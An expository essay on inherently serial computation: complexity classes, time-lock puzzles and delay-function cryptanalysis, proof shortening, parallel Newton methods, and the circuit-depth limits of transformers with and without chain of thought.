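| Evaluating a circuit, predicting Rule 110 | P | NC = P |

### A sequential method for a parallel problem

A long-used sequential method is much weaker evidence than P-completeness that a problem needs many dependent steps. One example is bipartite perfect matching, the problem of deciding whether *n* workers, each able to do some of *n* jobs, can all have different jobs. The textbook methods place one worker at a time by finding a series of reassignments that frees a suitable job, and the available reassignments depend on every earlier choice. Limaye and Husfeldt call this "an inherently sequential process". But in June 2026, Chatterjee,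 Ghosh and colleagues proved in *Bipartite Matching is in NC* that the problem has a shallow solution.

Their method avoids the reassignments. It uses a grid with a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 wherever the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. The determinant of this grid, a standard quantity in algebra, is a sum with one term for each way of giving everyone a different job. Some terms are positive and others negative, so they may cancel. For two workers who can both do both jobs, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, although two matchings exist. If random numbers replace the ones, say 3 and 5 in the first row and 2 and 7 in the second, the determinant is 3 × 7 − 5 × 2 = 11, and a nonzero result proves that a matching exists. Computing a determinant is in NC, even though Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools, is also sequential.

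*On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (Kopparty and Saraf, 2026) traces the random-number method to work by László Lovász in 1979. About ten years ago, Stephen Fenner, Rohit Gurjar and Thomas Thierauf eliminated the randomness, but their circuits were larger than polynomial size. Chatterjee and colleagues replace the random numbers with fixed blocks of numbers from coding theory, and their circuits need only polynomial size. Aaronson's *Bipartite matching is in NC!* describes this as solving a central problem in parallel algorithms that had been open since the 1980s.

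Before this result, nobody had shown matching to be P-complete, and the random method had been a reason for more than forty years to think that a shallow solution without randomness might exist. Whether a problem has been proved P-complete and whether it has a shallow random method are good things to look up for any problem that seems to need a chain. The result may not make any computer faster. In a comment on Limaye and Husfeldt's post, the complexity theorist Eric Allender doubts that it matters for graphics processors or machine learning, since a problem can be in NC even if its shallow circuits are far too large to be useful.

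### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this theory to machine learning. According to their Serial Scaling Hypothesis, progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They use "inherently serial" in the strong sense, for problems outside the class NC, which they call TC.

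They propose four kinds of problem as inherently serial, with support of varying strength. The first is cellular automata such as Rule 110, for which P-completeness has been proved. The second is the motion of many bodies that collide or attract one another. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can act as logic gates, so a shallow circuit that could predict every such table could also evaluate any circuit.

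Liu and colleagues study sequential decisions, in which each choice affects the situation the next choice is made in. They prove that, if NC and P differ, there are decision problems where finding even an approximately optimal choice takes an inherently serial computation. They constructed these problems for the proof, so the theorem doesn't establish how many everyday decisions resemble them.

The support for their fourth kind, mathematical question answering, is an analogy. In a school word problem, each quantity depends on earlier ones, much as each gate in a circuit depends on earlier gates. Word problems of unlimited length could probably encode any circuit. But the problems in GSM8K, the collection that Liu and colleagues cite, take between two and eight steps, which is too few for a theory about growth to be of much use.

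The size of the state is a better guide to whether a problem is inherently serial than the rule of thumb Liu and colleagues offer. By their rule, a problem is likely to be inherently serial if its computation forms a line of quick steps, each depending on the ones before. Products of permutations fit that description but can be computed in logarithmic depth. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements however long the shuffling goes on, whereas a row of *n* cells in Rule 110 has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, and no known compact description covers a long run of its updates.

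The paper acknowledges two limits to the hypothesis. First, it concerns the worst case, and a parallel method may handle most inputs that occur in practice. In Rule 110, for example, a row of zeros always stays a row of zeros, so no one needs to simulate it. Second, the hypothesis concerns exact answers, and an approximation found in parallel may be good enough. A weather forecaster does not need the path of every molecule to predict tomorrow's temperature to the nearest degree.

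Their third limit is that for problems outside P, the main obstacle is exponential total work, and depth matters less. This applies to their opening example, a hard Sudoku, which they say no algorithm can shortcut. Sudoku generalized to boards of any size is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial method for it, serial or parallel. Complexity classes describe how depth grows with problem size, so they don't apply to the ordinary board, which has a fixed 81 squares.

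Liu and colleagues conclude that networks of fixed depth are "provably incapable" of solving the four kinds of problem in general. These networks include the transformers behind today's language models and, by another of the paper's theorems, many diffusion models. The part about networks is proven, but the claim that the four kinds of problem lie outside NC depends on the unproven assumption that NC and P differ.

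### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that NC differs from P, or even that TC0 differs from NC1. The Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC, 2026), where theorists post new results, lists nearly three hundred reports between mid-February and late November 2026, with no announced proof of either separation among them.

Proofs that a problem needs depth exist for weaker circuits. In the 1980s, theorists showed that polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity in constant depth. Adding majority gates makes this possible, because the circuit can then count the ones in its input and determine whether the total is odd.

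For circuits with majority gates and their close relatives, the known lower bounds on size are very small. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems last checked in August 2026, lists the record as a bound of at least about *n*<sup>1 + *c*<sup>−*d*</sup></sup> wires for a circuit of depth *d* that computes parity, where *c* is about 2.41. At depth ten the exponent is 1.00015, so for a million inputs the formula gives barely more than one wire per input. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem instead of parity, for every *c* above 1 and in sufficiently deep circuits, would show that TC0 and NC1 differ. With *c* = 1.1, the formula gives about 200 wires per input at depth ten. Nobody has proved such a bound since the 2.41 bound appeared in 1997.

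Proving that a problem lies outside TC0 is difficult for a known reason. Most proofs that a type of circuit cannot compute a function use an easily tested property that most functions have but that no function computed by those circuits has. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that such a "natural" proof would also give a way to tell truly random functions from pseudorandom ones, which cryptographers design to look random. TC0 circuits can compute some functions that cryptographers believe to be secure against such tests. If the cryptographers are right, no natural proof can show that a problem lies outside TC0.

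Finding how much total work a problem needs is hardly easier. In October 2026, Om Swostik Mishra and Rahul Santhanam posted a proof on ECCC that a particular function in P needs a circuit with about 3.5*n* gates. The previous record was 3.1*n*. Theorists believe that many problems in P need far more gates, but cannot prove it for any specific one.

The evidence for both assumptions is therefore mostly that many people have looked for shallow methods and found none. Three other assumptions had similar support until they were refuted in October 2026. Two of them concern common tasks. Researchers had assumed that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero (3SUM) must grow essentially like *n*<sup>2</sup>, and that the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network must grow essentially like *n*<sup>3</sup>. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska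 Williams reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves only about 1% of the time, ignoring constant factors, but any lower exponent was enough to refute the assumption.

The third was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve it in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. A day after OpenAI announced an algorithm that takes less than exponential time, Cook (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis was false. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better of the algorithm's two versions is faster than trying every combination only for inputs with at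 least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

All three assumptions were about total work, so disproving them did not change the known depth of these problems. A circuit can test every set of three numbers in a list at once, using constant depth and about *n*<sup>3</sup> gates, so 3SUM was already in TC0. For shortest routes, an algorithm can find the best routes of up to two links, then up to four, then up to eight, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand points. Even 3-SAT can be solved in constant depth with an exponential number of gates.

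The refutations do affect how much confidence a long record of failed attempts deserves. NC ≠ P seems safer than the three assumptions were, because a tiny improvement in an exponent would not refute it. Someone would have to compress every polynomial-length chain to polylogarithmic depth. TC0 ≠ NC1 seems less safe, because refuting it would remove only a logarithmic number of rounds. Either could be refuted without practical effect if the circuits that did so were as large as the inputs in Szeider's calculation.

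## Looking for structure that makes the chain unnecessary

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires when the solver has only the input. A solver who also knows something about the numbers, logic or physical system involved can sometimes skip nearly the whole chain.

### Time-lock puzzles

Cryptographers have built puzzles on this difference in knowledge. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message, such as a sealed bid or a private diary, so that nobody could read it before a set time. They needed a puzzle whose solution takes a long series of steps that can't be divided among computers. A key short enough for one computer to find in a month by trying every possibility would not work, because the tries don't depend on each other and thirty computers would finish in a day.

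They chose repeated squaring. The solver squares a number, divides by a fixed number *n*, keeps only the remainder, squares that, and so on. With *n* = 253, ten squarings of 2 give:

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

The third squaring gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. In a real puzzle, the solver needs the last number to recover the key to the message.

Unlike "square and add one", repeated squaring has a compact description. Squaring a number ten times is the same as raising it to the power 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. But the exponent doubles with every squaring. After a trillion squarings it would have a trillion binary digits, and the usual way to raise a number to that power still takes a trillion squarings.

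Someone who knows that 253 = 11 × 23 can shrink the exponent. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 10 powers on division by 11, and every 22 on division by 23. Dividing 1,024 by 10 leaves 4, so 2<sup>1024</sup> has the same remainder on division by 11 as 2<sup>4</sup> = 16, and that remainder is 5. Dividing 1,024 by 22 leaves 12, so 2<sup>1024</sup> has the same remainder on division by 23 as 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096, and that remainder is 2. The only number below 253 that leaves 5 on division by 11 and 2 on division by 23 is 71, so 2<sup>1024</sup> leaves 71 on division by 253.

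The maker of a puzzle chooses the primes *p* and *q*, so can always do this by reducing the exponent modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Everyone else would have to factor *n*, which is infeasible if the primes are large enough. Even so, Rivest and colleagues wrote only that repeated squaring "seems" to be intrinsically sequential, on the grounds that they knew of no good way to parallelise it.

In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, called LCS35, which he expected to last 35 years. It required about 80 trillion squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number, but anyone who knew the number's factors would have needed only a little over two thousand. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it in 2019 without the factors. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Fabrot ran an ordinary desktop processor for three and a half years, or about 700,000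 squarings a second. A team called Cryptophage was about to finish the same calculation after two months, using a new squaring algorithm on a programmable chip, at roughly 15 million a second.

Both went through the whole chain. Squaring a 2,048-bit number takes many small multiplications, and hardware can do some of them at the same time, so each squaring could be made faster. Rivest said that the basic challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that squaring had become much faster than he had predicted. His forecast was wrong by 15 years, even though nobody had found a way to skip any of the squarings.

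### A function that only looked sequential

Other puzzles of this type have fared worse. A verifiable delay function is a calculation that takes a set time no matter how many processors are used, but whose answer anyone can check quickly. Developers of the Ethereum blockchain wanted one to stop participants from rigging random draws. Several participants contribute to a shared random number, and the last could try different contributions and keep the one that gave the most favourable result. If the result took long enough to compute, the last participant would have to contribute before knowing it.

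Their candidate, MinRoot, takes a fifth root modulo a prime of about 256 bits, does a little addition, and repeats this about a trillion times. The standard way to take one such root uses about 256 squarings in series. The designers assumed that parallel hardware could not be much faster, and a company had already developed a chip to compute MinRoot.

*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) showed that the assumption was false. Its best methods use the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. Modulo 47, for example, the fifth root of 2 is 28 and the fifth root of 3 is 14. Someone who has stored those two values can find the fifth root of 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 without calculating another root, by multiplying 28 × 28 × 14 to get 25 modulo 47.

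A number such as 37 does not split into small primes, but multiplying it by a suitable number can give one that does. Multiplying 37 by 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 gives 1,184, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 47. Since 9 is 3 × 3 and the fifth root of 3 is 14, the fifth root of 9 is 14 × 14, which leaves 8. Dividing by 2, the fifth root of 32, gives 4 as the fifth root of 37, and indeed 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 leaves 37. With a large prime, most multipliers fail, but a great many processors can each try a different one at the same time.

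An attack on MinRoot could, by one estimate, cut the time to compute one root from 256 units to 13, using about 540 million processors and a large table of stored values. MinRoot's designers had claimed that no attacker could gain more than a factor of two. It is unclear whether anyone could build such a machine, since the estimate ignores communication time between processors. The attack also shortens each round without reducing the number of rounds, so the trillion rounds must still run one after another.

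In their *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues at the Ethereum Foundation described the attack as the result of a three-day effort by leading cryptographers and advised against using delay functions in Ethereum for the time being. Mathematicians had long used the attack's main idea to compute discrete logarithms, and Biryukov and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Leonard Adleman and Kireeti Kompella with the same basic approach to parallel calculation. But to judge MinRoot's security, its designers had relied on attacks developed for hash functions and encryption, where hardly anyone had studied how to use millions of processors to make a small calculation a few times faster. The absence of a known shortcut was therefore poor evidence that none existed, because few people had been looking for one of this kind.

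There is stronger evidence that repeated squaring modulo *n* is hard to speed up. Biryukov and colleagues cite a proof that, for methods that use only general arithmetic operations, speeding it up is as hard as factoring *n*. The proof would not rule out a method that exploits how the numbers are written or what their factors are, and the attack on MinRoot was a method of that kind.

### Stronger assumptions and shorter proofs

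A proof is a chain too, since its lines follow from earlier ones. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that some proofs become enormously shorter in a stronger logical system. For any function *f* that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of some length *L* in the stronger system, but their shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than *f*(*L*).

A sentence that refers to its own proofs shows how this happens. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Let G be the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols". If such a proof existed, G would be false, and one could show this within Peano arithmetic by checking the proof. Peano arithmetic would then prove both G and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, G is true.

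If we add "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an axiom, we can turn that paragraph into a formal proof of manageable length. G can also be proved in Peano arithmetic without the extra axiom, by checking every string of fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols and finding that none is a proof of G. But because G is true, that proof must itself have at least 10<sup>100</sup> symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

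Gödel had already shown that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so anyone who wants the short proof has to accept the new axiom on other grounds.

The philosopher George Boolos gave a less contrived example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It defines a function *f* by three rules:

- *f*(*n*, 1) = 2
- *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2
- *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*))

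These imply that *f*(1, *x*) is 2*x*, *f*(2, *x*) is 2<sup>*x*</sup>, and *f*(3, *x*) is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. Suppose that 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, so does the next one. Then *f*(5, 5) has D.

Most people see this at once. First-order logic, the standard formal system, can make general claims about individual things but not about their properties. The obvious proof in it goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on. Combining steps in pairs, by proving first that D passes from *x* to *x* + 2 and then from *x* to *x* + 4, shortens the proof, but not nearly enough. Boolos proved that the number of symbols in any first-order derivation is at least the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. The value of a tower of just five twos has 19,729 digits.

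Second-order logic also allows general claims about properties, which shortens the proof to about a page. The proof uses the numbers that have every property that holds of 1 and passes from each number to the next. It shows that *f*, applied to two such numbers, always gives another, so *f*(5, 5) is one of them and has D. This argument doesn't depend on how large *f*(5, 5) is, so it avoids working up to that number as the long proof does.

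### Giving names to what one has worked out

A new concept can also shorten a chain without any new axioms. Mathematicians prove a lemma once and then cite it, and programmers write a function once and then call it. DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, does something similar when it writes programs to fit examples. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, looks for parts that the solutions share, and adds the useful ones to its library as new functions. It also trains a neural network to guide the next round of search.

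One of DreamCoder's tasks was to sort a list. From simple list operations, it had built up functions for selecting elements, then for finding the largest, and then for finding the *n*th in order of size. With the last of these, a sorting program needs five function calls. It finds the first element in order, then the second, and so on to the end of the list. DreamCoder found this program within about ten minutes. The same program has 32 function calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years.

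The gap is so large because the choices multiply. If a searcher had ten options for each call, there would be 100,000 programs with five calls and 10<sup>32</sup> with 32. A larger library gives more options at each call, but this expands the search much less than the shorter program shrinks it.

However, the short program runs no faster than the long one, because each call to a learned function still carries out all the operations inside it, in the same order. This way of sorting is slow, since it searches the list again for each element. DreamCoder shortened the chain of decisions needed to find a program, and anyone who reports a five-step solution should say whether they are counting the steps to find it or to run it.

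### Two lengths for one proof

The largest recent example of shortening is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with major consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's main mathematical library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

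Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the two versions prove identical statements and use only Lean's three standard axioms. The short proof was therefore available in the same system from the start, so this was not a speed-up of Gödel's kind.

Sernau put the reduction at roughly two hundredfold, from about 15 million lines to 76,000. This is partly because Alpöge had not tried to be brief. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as finding big numbers funny and adding, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". The counts also differ in what they include. The 76,000 figure covers only code, and the compact edition has 113,000 lines with comments and blanks.

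Deleting everything that the final theorem did not use would have shortened the original proof by at most about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. Jay (2026) reports this in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI that describes a volunteer project's analysis of the proof. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest built the tools it needed, including whole theories that Lean's library had lacked.

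Sernau disclosed little about the method, but Jay reports the outline. Sernau replaced defined terms with their definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then packed the result into definitions again. Flattening the proof allowed simplifications across the boundaries between the proof's 175,000 files. Some parts needed completely new arguments, one of which removed all the material connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a separate question in number theory. Nobody has published how much of the saving came from new arguments and how much from better packing.

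Later work suggests that small edits had reached their limit. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) tracks the longer, readable edition, which has about 480,000 lines including documentation. By 27 November volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the number of declarations on which the final theorem depends had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who had been working on a shorter version, thinks the next large reduction will take a bigger step.

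Line counts measure total work, so we can't tell from these figures how much the serial depth fell. A computer can check many of the files in parallel, and the longest series of lemmas, each relying on the one before, may have shrunk by a factor much larger or smaller than two hundred. For a language model that writes the proof out token by token, the number of serial steps would fall in proportion to the proof's length. But Sernau and Claude had the long proof to work from, so their rewriting is not evidence about whether anyone could have found the short one first.

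### Correcting a whole trajectory at once

Physical simulations and some neural networks produce a trajectory, a series of states in which each follows from the last. Instead of calculating the states in order, parallel Newton methods guess all of them at once, check how badly each fits the one before it, and correct them all together.

Take a rule that turns a number *s* between 0 and 1 into 2.5 × *s* × (1 − *s*), starting from 0.5. Like "square and add one", it has no known compact form when repeated. But if we already have a rough guess for a state, we can replace the curve near that guess with a straight line. Each corrected state is then a fixed number times the corrected state before it, plus another fixed number. The savings account with monthly interest and deposits had this form, so a computer can combine the steps in pairs. Guessing 0.5 for every state gives:

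| | *s*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>3</sub> | *s*<sub>4</sub> | *s*<sub>5</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| After one correction | 0.6250 | 0.6250 | 0.6250 | 0.6250 | 0.6250 |
| After two | 0.6250 | 0.5859 | 0.6104 | 0.5951 | 0.6046 |
| After three | 0.6250 | 0.5859 | 0.6065 | 0.5967 | 0.6016 |
| Calculated in order | 0.6250 | 0.5859 | 0.6065 | 0.5966 | 0.6017 |

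After three corrections, every state is within 0.0001 of its true value, whether the trajectory has five states or a thousand. With a thousand states, each correction takes ten rounds of combining pairs, so about thirty rounds replace a thousand steps.

This works because the rule shrinks errors. Near 0.6, where the trajectory settles, each step halves a small error. If we multiply by 4 instead of 2.5, errors double at each step on average, so an error of one part in 10<sup>15</sup> grows to the size of the state itself in about fifty steps.

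The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, define it as:

λ = lim<sub>*T*→∞</sub> (1/*T*) log ‖*J*<sub>*T*</sub> *J*<sub>*T*−1</sub> ⋯ *J*<sub>1</sub>‖

Here *J*<sub>*t*</sub> is a grid of slopes showing how each part of the state after step *t* responds to a small change in each part of the state before that step. The double bars denote how much the product of the grids can stretch an error. After *t* steps, a small error has grown or shrunk by a factor of about e<sup>λ*t*</sup>. For a state that is a single number, λ is the average logarithm of the slope's size. For the first rule above, λ is −0.69, and for the second it is +0.69 for almost every starting point.

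Gonzalez and colleagues call a system predictable if λ is negative. They prove that a parallel Newton method can then find all *T* states in time that grows at most like (log *T*)<sup>2</sup>. The method needs about log *T* corrections, and each takes about log *T* rounds. For a million steps, (log<sub>2</sub> *T*)<sup>2</sup> is about 400, though constant factors make the actual number of rounds higher. The total work goes up because a state of *D* numbers has a *D*-by-*D* grid of slopes at every step, and the computer has to multiply these grids together.

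With a positive λ, the checks between neighbouring states are no longer a good measure of how wrong a guess is. A trajectory that breaks the rule very slightly at the first step and follows it perfectly from then on fails only one check, and only narrowly. In a predictable system it would stay close to the true trajectory, but in a chaotic one the two soon become unrelated. The method still finds the true trajectory within *T* corrections, because each correction makes at least one more state exactly right, as the table shows. But *T* corrections take longer than calculating the *T* states in order.

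The Newton method avoids a known limit on parallel speedup by giving the answer only to a chosen precision. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, recounts that in 1975 Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung showed that parallel processors speed up linear recursions but in general not those of higher degree. The rule in the table has degree two, so applying it *T* times gives a polynomial of degree 2<sup>*T*</sup>. A multiplication can at most double the degree, so computing that polynomial exactly takes at least *T* multiplications in series. A good approximation doesn't require the full polynomial, because the early states of a predictable system soon have little effect on later ones.

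Using the method therefore requires knowing that errors die out along the trajectory. For many years researchers did not look for this in recurrent neural networks, which update a hidden state with every new input. They called these networks "inherently sequential" and gave this as one reason for moving to transformers. In 2023 two groups, led by Federico Danieli and Yi Heng Lim, independently combined Newton's method with the pairwise technique. Gonzalez notes that all the necessary ingredients had been in the literature for at least thirty years, scattered among fields whose researchers seldom read one another's work.

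## Counting the steps that one pass of a network can do

Transformers process all the input tokens at the same time, rather than one after another as recurrent networks do. The drawback is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to produce its next token, whether the input is a sentence or a book.

### Wider, but hardly deeper

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer revises all the vectors. It begins with attention. Each position compares its own vector with those at earlier positions, gives each of them a score, and takes an average weighted by the scores:

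*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*s*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*j*</sub>) / *Z*<sub>*i*</sub>) · *h*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *h*<sub>*j*</sub> is the vector at position *j*, *s* is the score, and *Z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the sum of all the scores for position *i*. A small network then combines this average with the position's own vector and passes the result to the next layer.

Within a layer, the computation at one position doesn't depend on the results at the others. A longer text means more averages with more terms in each, but a computer with enough processors can compute them all at once. Only the addition inside each average takes more sequential steps, and their number grows very slowly because the computer can add the terms in pairs.

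In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) counted the elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, on the longest path through one pass of Google's Gemma 3 models. For the version with 27 billion weights, the path has at most 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> *T* operations on a text of *T* tokens. At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, this upper limit is 11,662, only 3% more than for a single token.

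Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for any standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *d*⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *S*⌉ + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* the number of entries in each vector and *S* the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 entries and a million tokens, the formula gives about 8,900 operations in series. Among open-weight models that write a chain of thought, none was found above 17,000. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a higher figure, 21,235, for one of the Gemma 4 models, but that is an upper bound from an automatic tool with different rules for what counts as one operation.

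These numbers have grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have mostly added depth by having models write more tokens, since each token adds a pass.

### A transformer as a constant-depth circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class for constant-depth circuits with majority gates. For an input of *n* tokens, the theorem has three conditions:

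- The number of layers does not grow with *n*.
- Each vector has at most *c* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, for some constant *c*.
- Computing a score, or combining an average with a vector, takes an amount of working memory that also grows no faster than log *n*.

The proof replaces the network with a circuit, layer by layer. A vector of *c* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits has at most *n*<sup>*c*</sup> possible values, so a table of all of them has polynomial size, and a circuit can look up an entry in depth three. Within each layer, the circuit looks up the scores, adds them, looks up the weighted vectors, adds those, and looks up the combined result. If adding *n* numbers takes depth *a*, which is constant with majority gates, each layer takes depth 9 + 2*a*. Including a look-up for the input, the circuit for a network with *d* layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d*, which does not depend on *n*.

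The condition on bits is generous, because real models use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the text is. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for a constant number of bits. One pass then stays within AC0, the constant-depth circuits without majority gates, which cannot compute parity.

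If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also warn that their theorem applies only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve small cases of the same problems.

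### What written tokens add

The theorem applies to a single pass, but a model that reads its own output makes many passes. Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. It can write the value of one gate per token, looking up the values it needs in earlier tokens. The five-cup problem can therefore be solved with a number of tokens proportional to the number of shuffles, and any problem in P can be solved with a polynomial number.

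A very short chain adds nothing in this theory. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 60 tokens and writes log<sub>2</sub> *n* of them. It could write about *n*<sup>5.9</sup> different chains, a polynomial number. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the only chain whose every token is what the model would have written next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) had already shown that a logarithmic number of tokens adds little, while a linear number helps with sequential problems.

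*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that looks more like everyday reasoning. The input lists the links of two separate chains in jumbled order, followed by a starting point, and the model must name the end of the chain that contains that point. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can always do this in one pass. If the model writes out its steps, one layer is enough, because at each step it only has to find the link that starts at the current point and write down where that link leads.

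### The ceiling of a task

These results concern exact answers on every input. Somebody who wants to know what a model loses without its chain needs a theory of accuracy. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, supply one. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit reaches on it. In symbols, for circuits of depth at most *d* with at most *n*<sup>*s*</sup> gates:

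ceiling<sub>*n*</sub>(*d*, *s*) = max<sub>*C*</sub> Pr[*C*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)]

The probability is over random inputs *x* of length *n*, *y*(*x*) is the right answer, and *C* may also use random bits. The definition has to fix *d* and *s* first because, without a limit on size, *C* could contain a table of all the answers and the ceiling would always be 1.

He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality. A task has the weakest degree if no constant-depth circuit is right on every input. They call this "inherently serial"; in this report it is called "beyond constant depth". A task is average-case serial if every constant-depth circuit fails on at least some fixed fraction of long inputs, and maximally serial if no such circuit does noticeably better than guessing.

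Products of permutations give an example of each. In the table, Z60 means addition on a clock face with 60 positions, and S5 means all 120 rearrangements of five cups. Each element of A4 × Z5 pairs one of the 12 even rearrangements of four cups with one of five positions on a dial. Inputs are uniformly random unless stated otherwise.

| Product to compute | Guessing | Ceiling for long inputs | Degree |
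|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | none |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | none |
| A5, with almost all inputs having at most three shuffles that move a cup | – | 1 | beyond constant depth only |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | average-case serial |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | maximally serial |

The ceiling for S5 is twice the guessing rate because a circuit can count the odd shuffles to find whether the final arrangement is odd or even, which leaves 60 arrangements to guess among. The ceiling depends heavily on the choice of inputs. In the row with three moving shuffles, a circuit can pick out those three and look up their product, so a model could score nearly 100% in one pass on a task that is beyond constant depth in the worst case.

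### Necessity, Depth and Locality

All three of He and colleagues' theorems rest on the observation that running a transformer a constant number of times is still a constant-depth computation. Each pass is a constant-depth circuit, and connecting a constant number of these in sequence gives another constant-depth circuit. This also holds if a hidden vector, instead of a token, is carried from each pass to the next.

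The necessity claim is that accuracy falls to the ceiling or below when a finished chain is replaced with material that does not depend on its content, such as filler or the question repeated. The model may have used a thousand passes to write the chain, but those passes no longer affect the answer. The answer now depends only on a constant-depth rule for making the replacement, followed by one pass.

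Depth concerns imitations. Suppose a constant-depth circuit writes chains that resemble the model's own. He and colleagues measure the imitation error by the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two produce the same chains with the same probabilities and 1 if they have no chain in common. Averaged over inputs,

imitation error ≥ model's accuracy − ceiling

The proof uses the imitation as the replacement in Necessity. Swapping one set of chains for another changes the accuracy by at most the distance between them, and the accuracy after the swap is at most the ceiling. Therefore, if a model solves A5 perfectly by writing the running products, an imitator can get the whole chain right on at most about one long input in sixty.

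According to Locality, a constant-depth circuit can compute the answer from the input and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does, because the model's own last pass is such a circuit.

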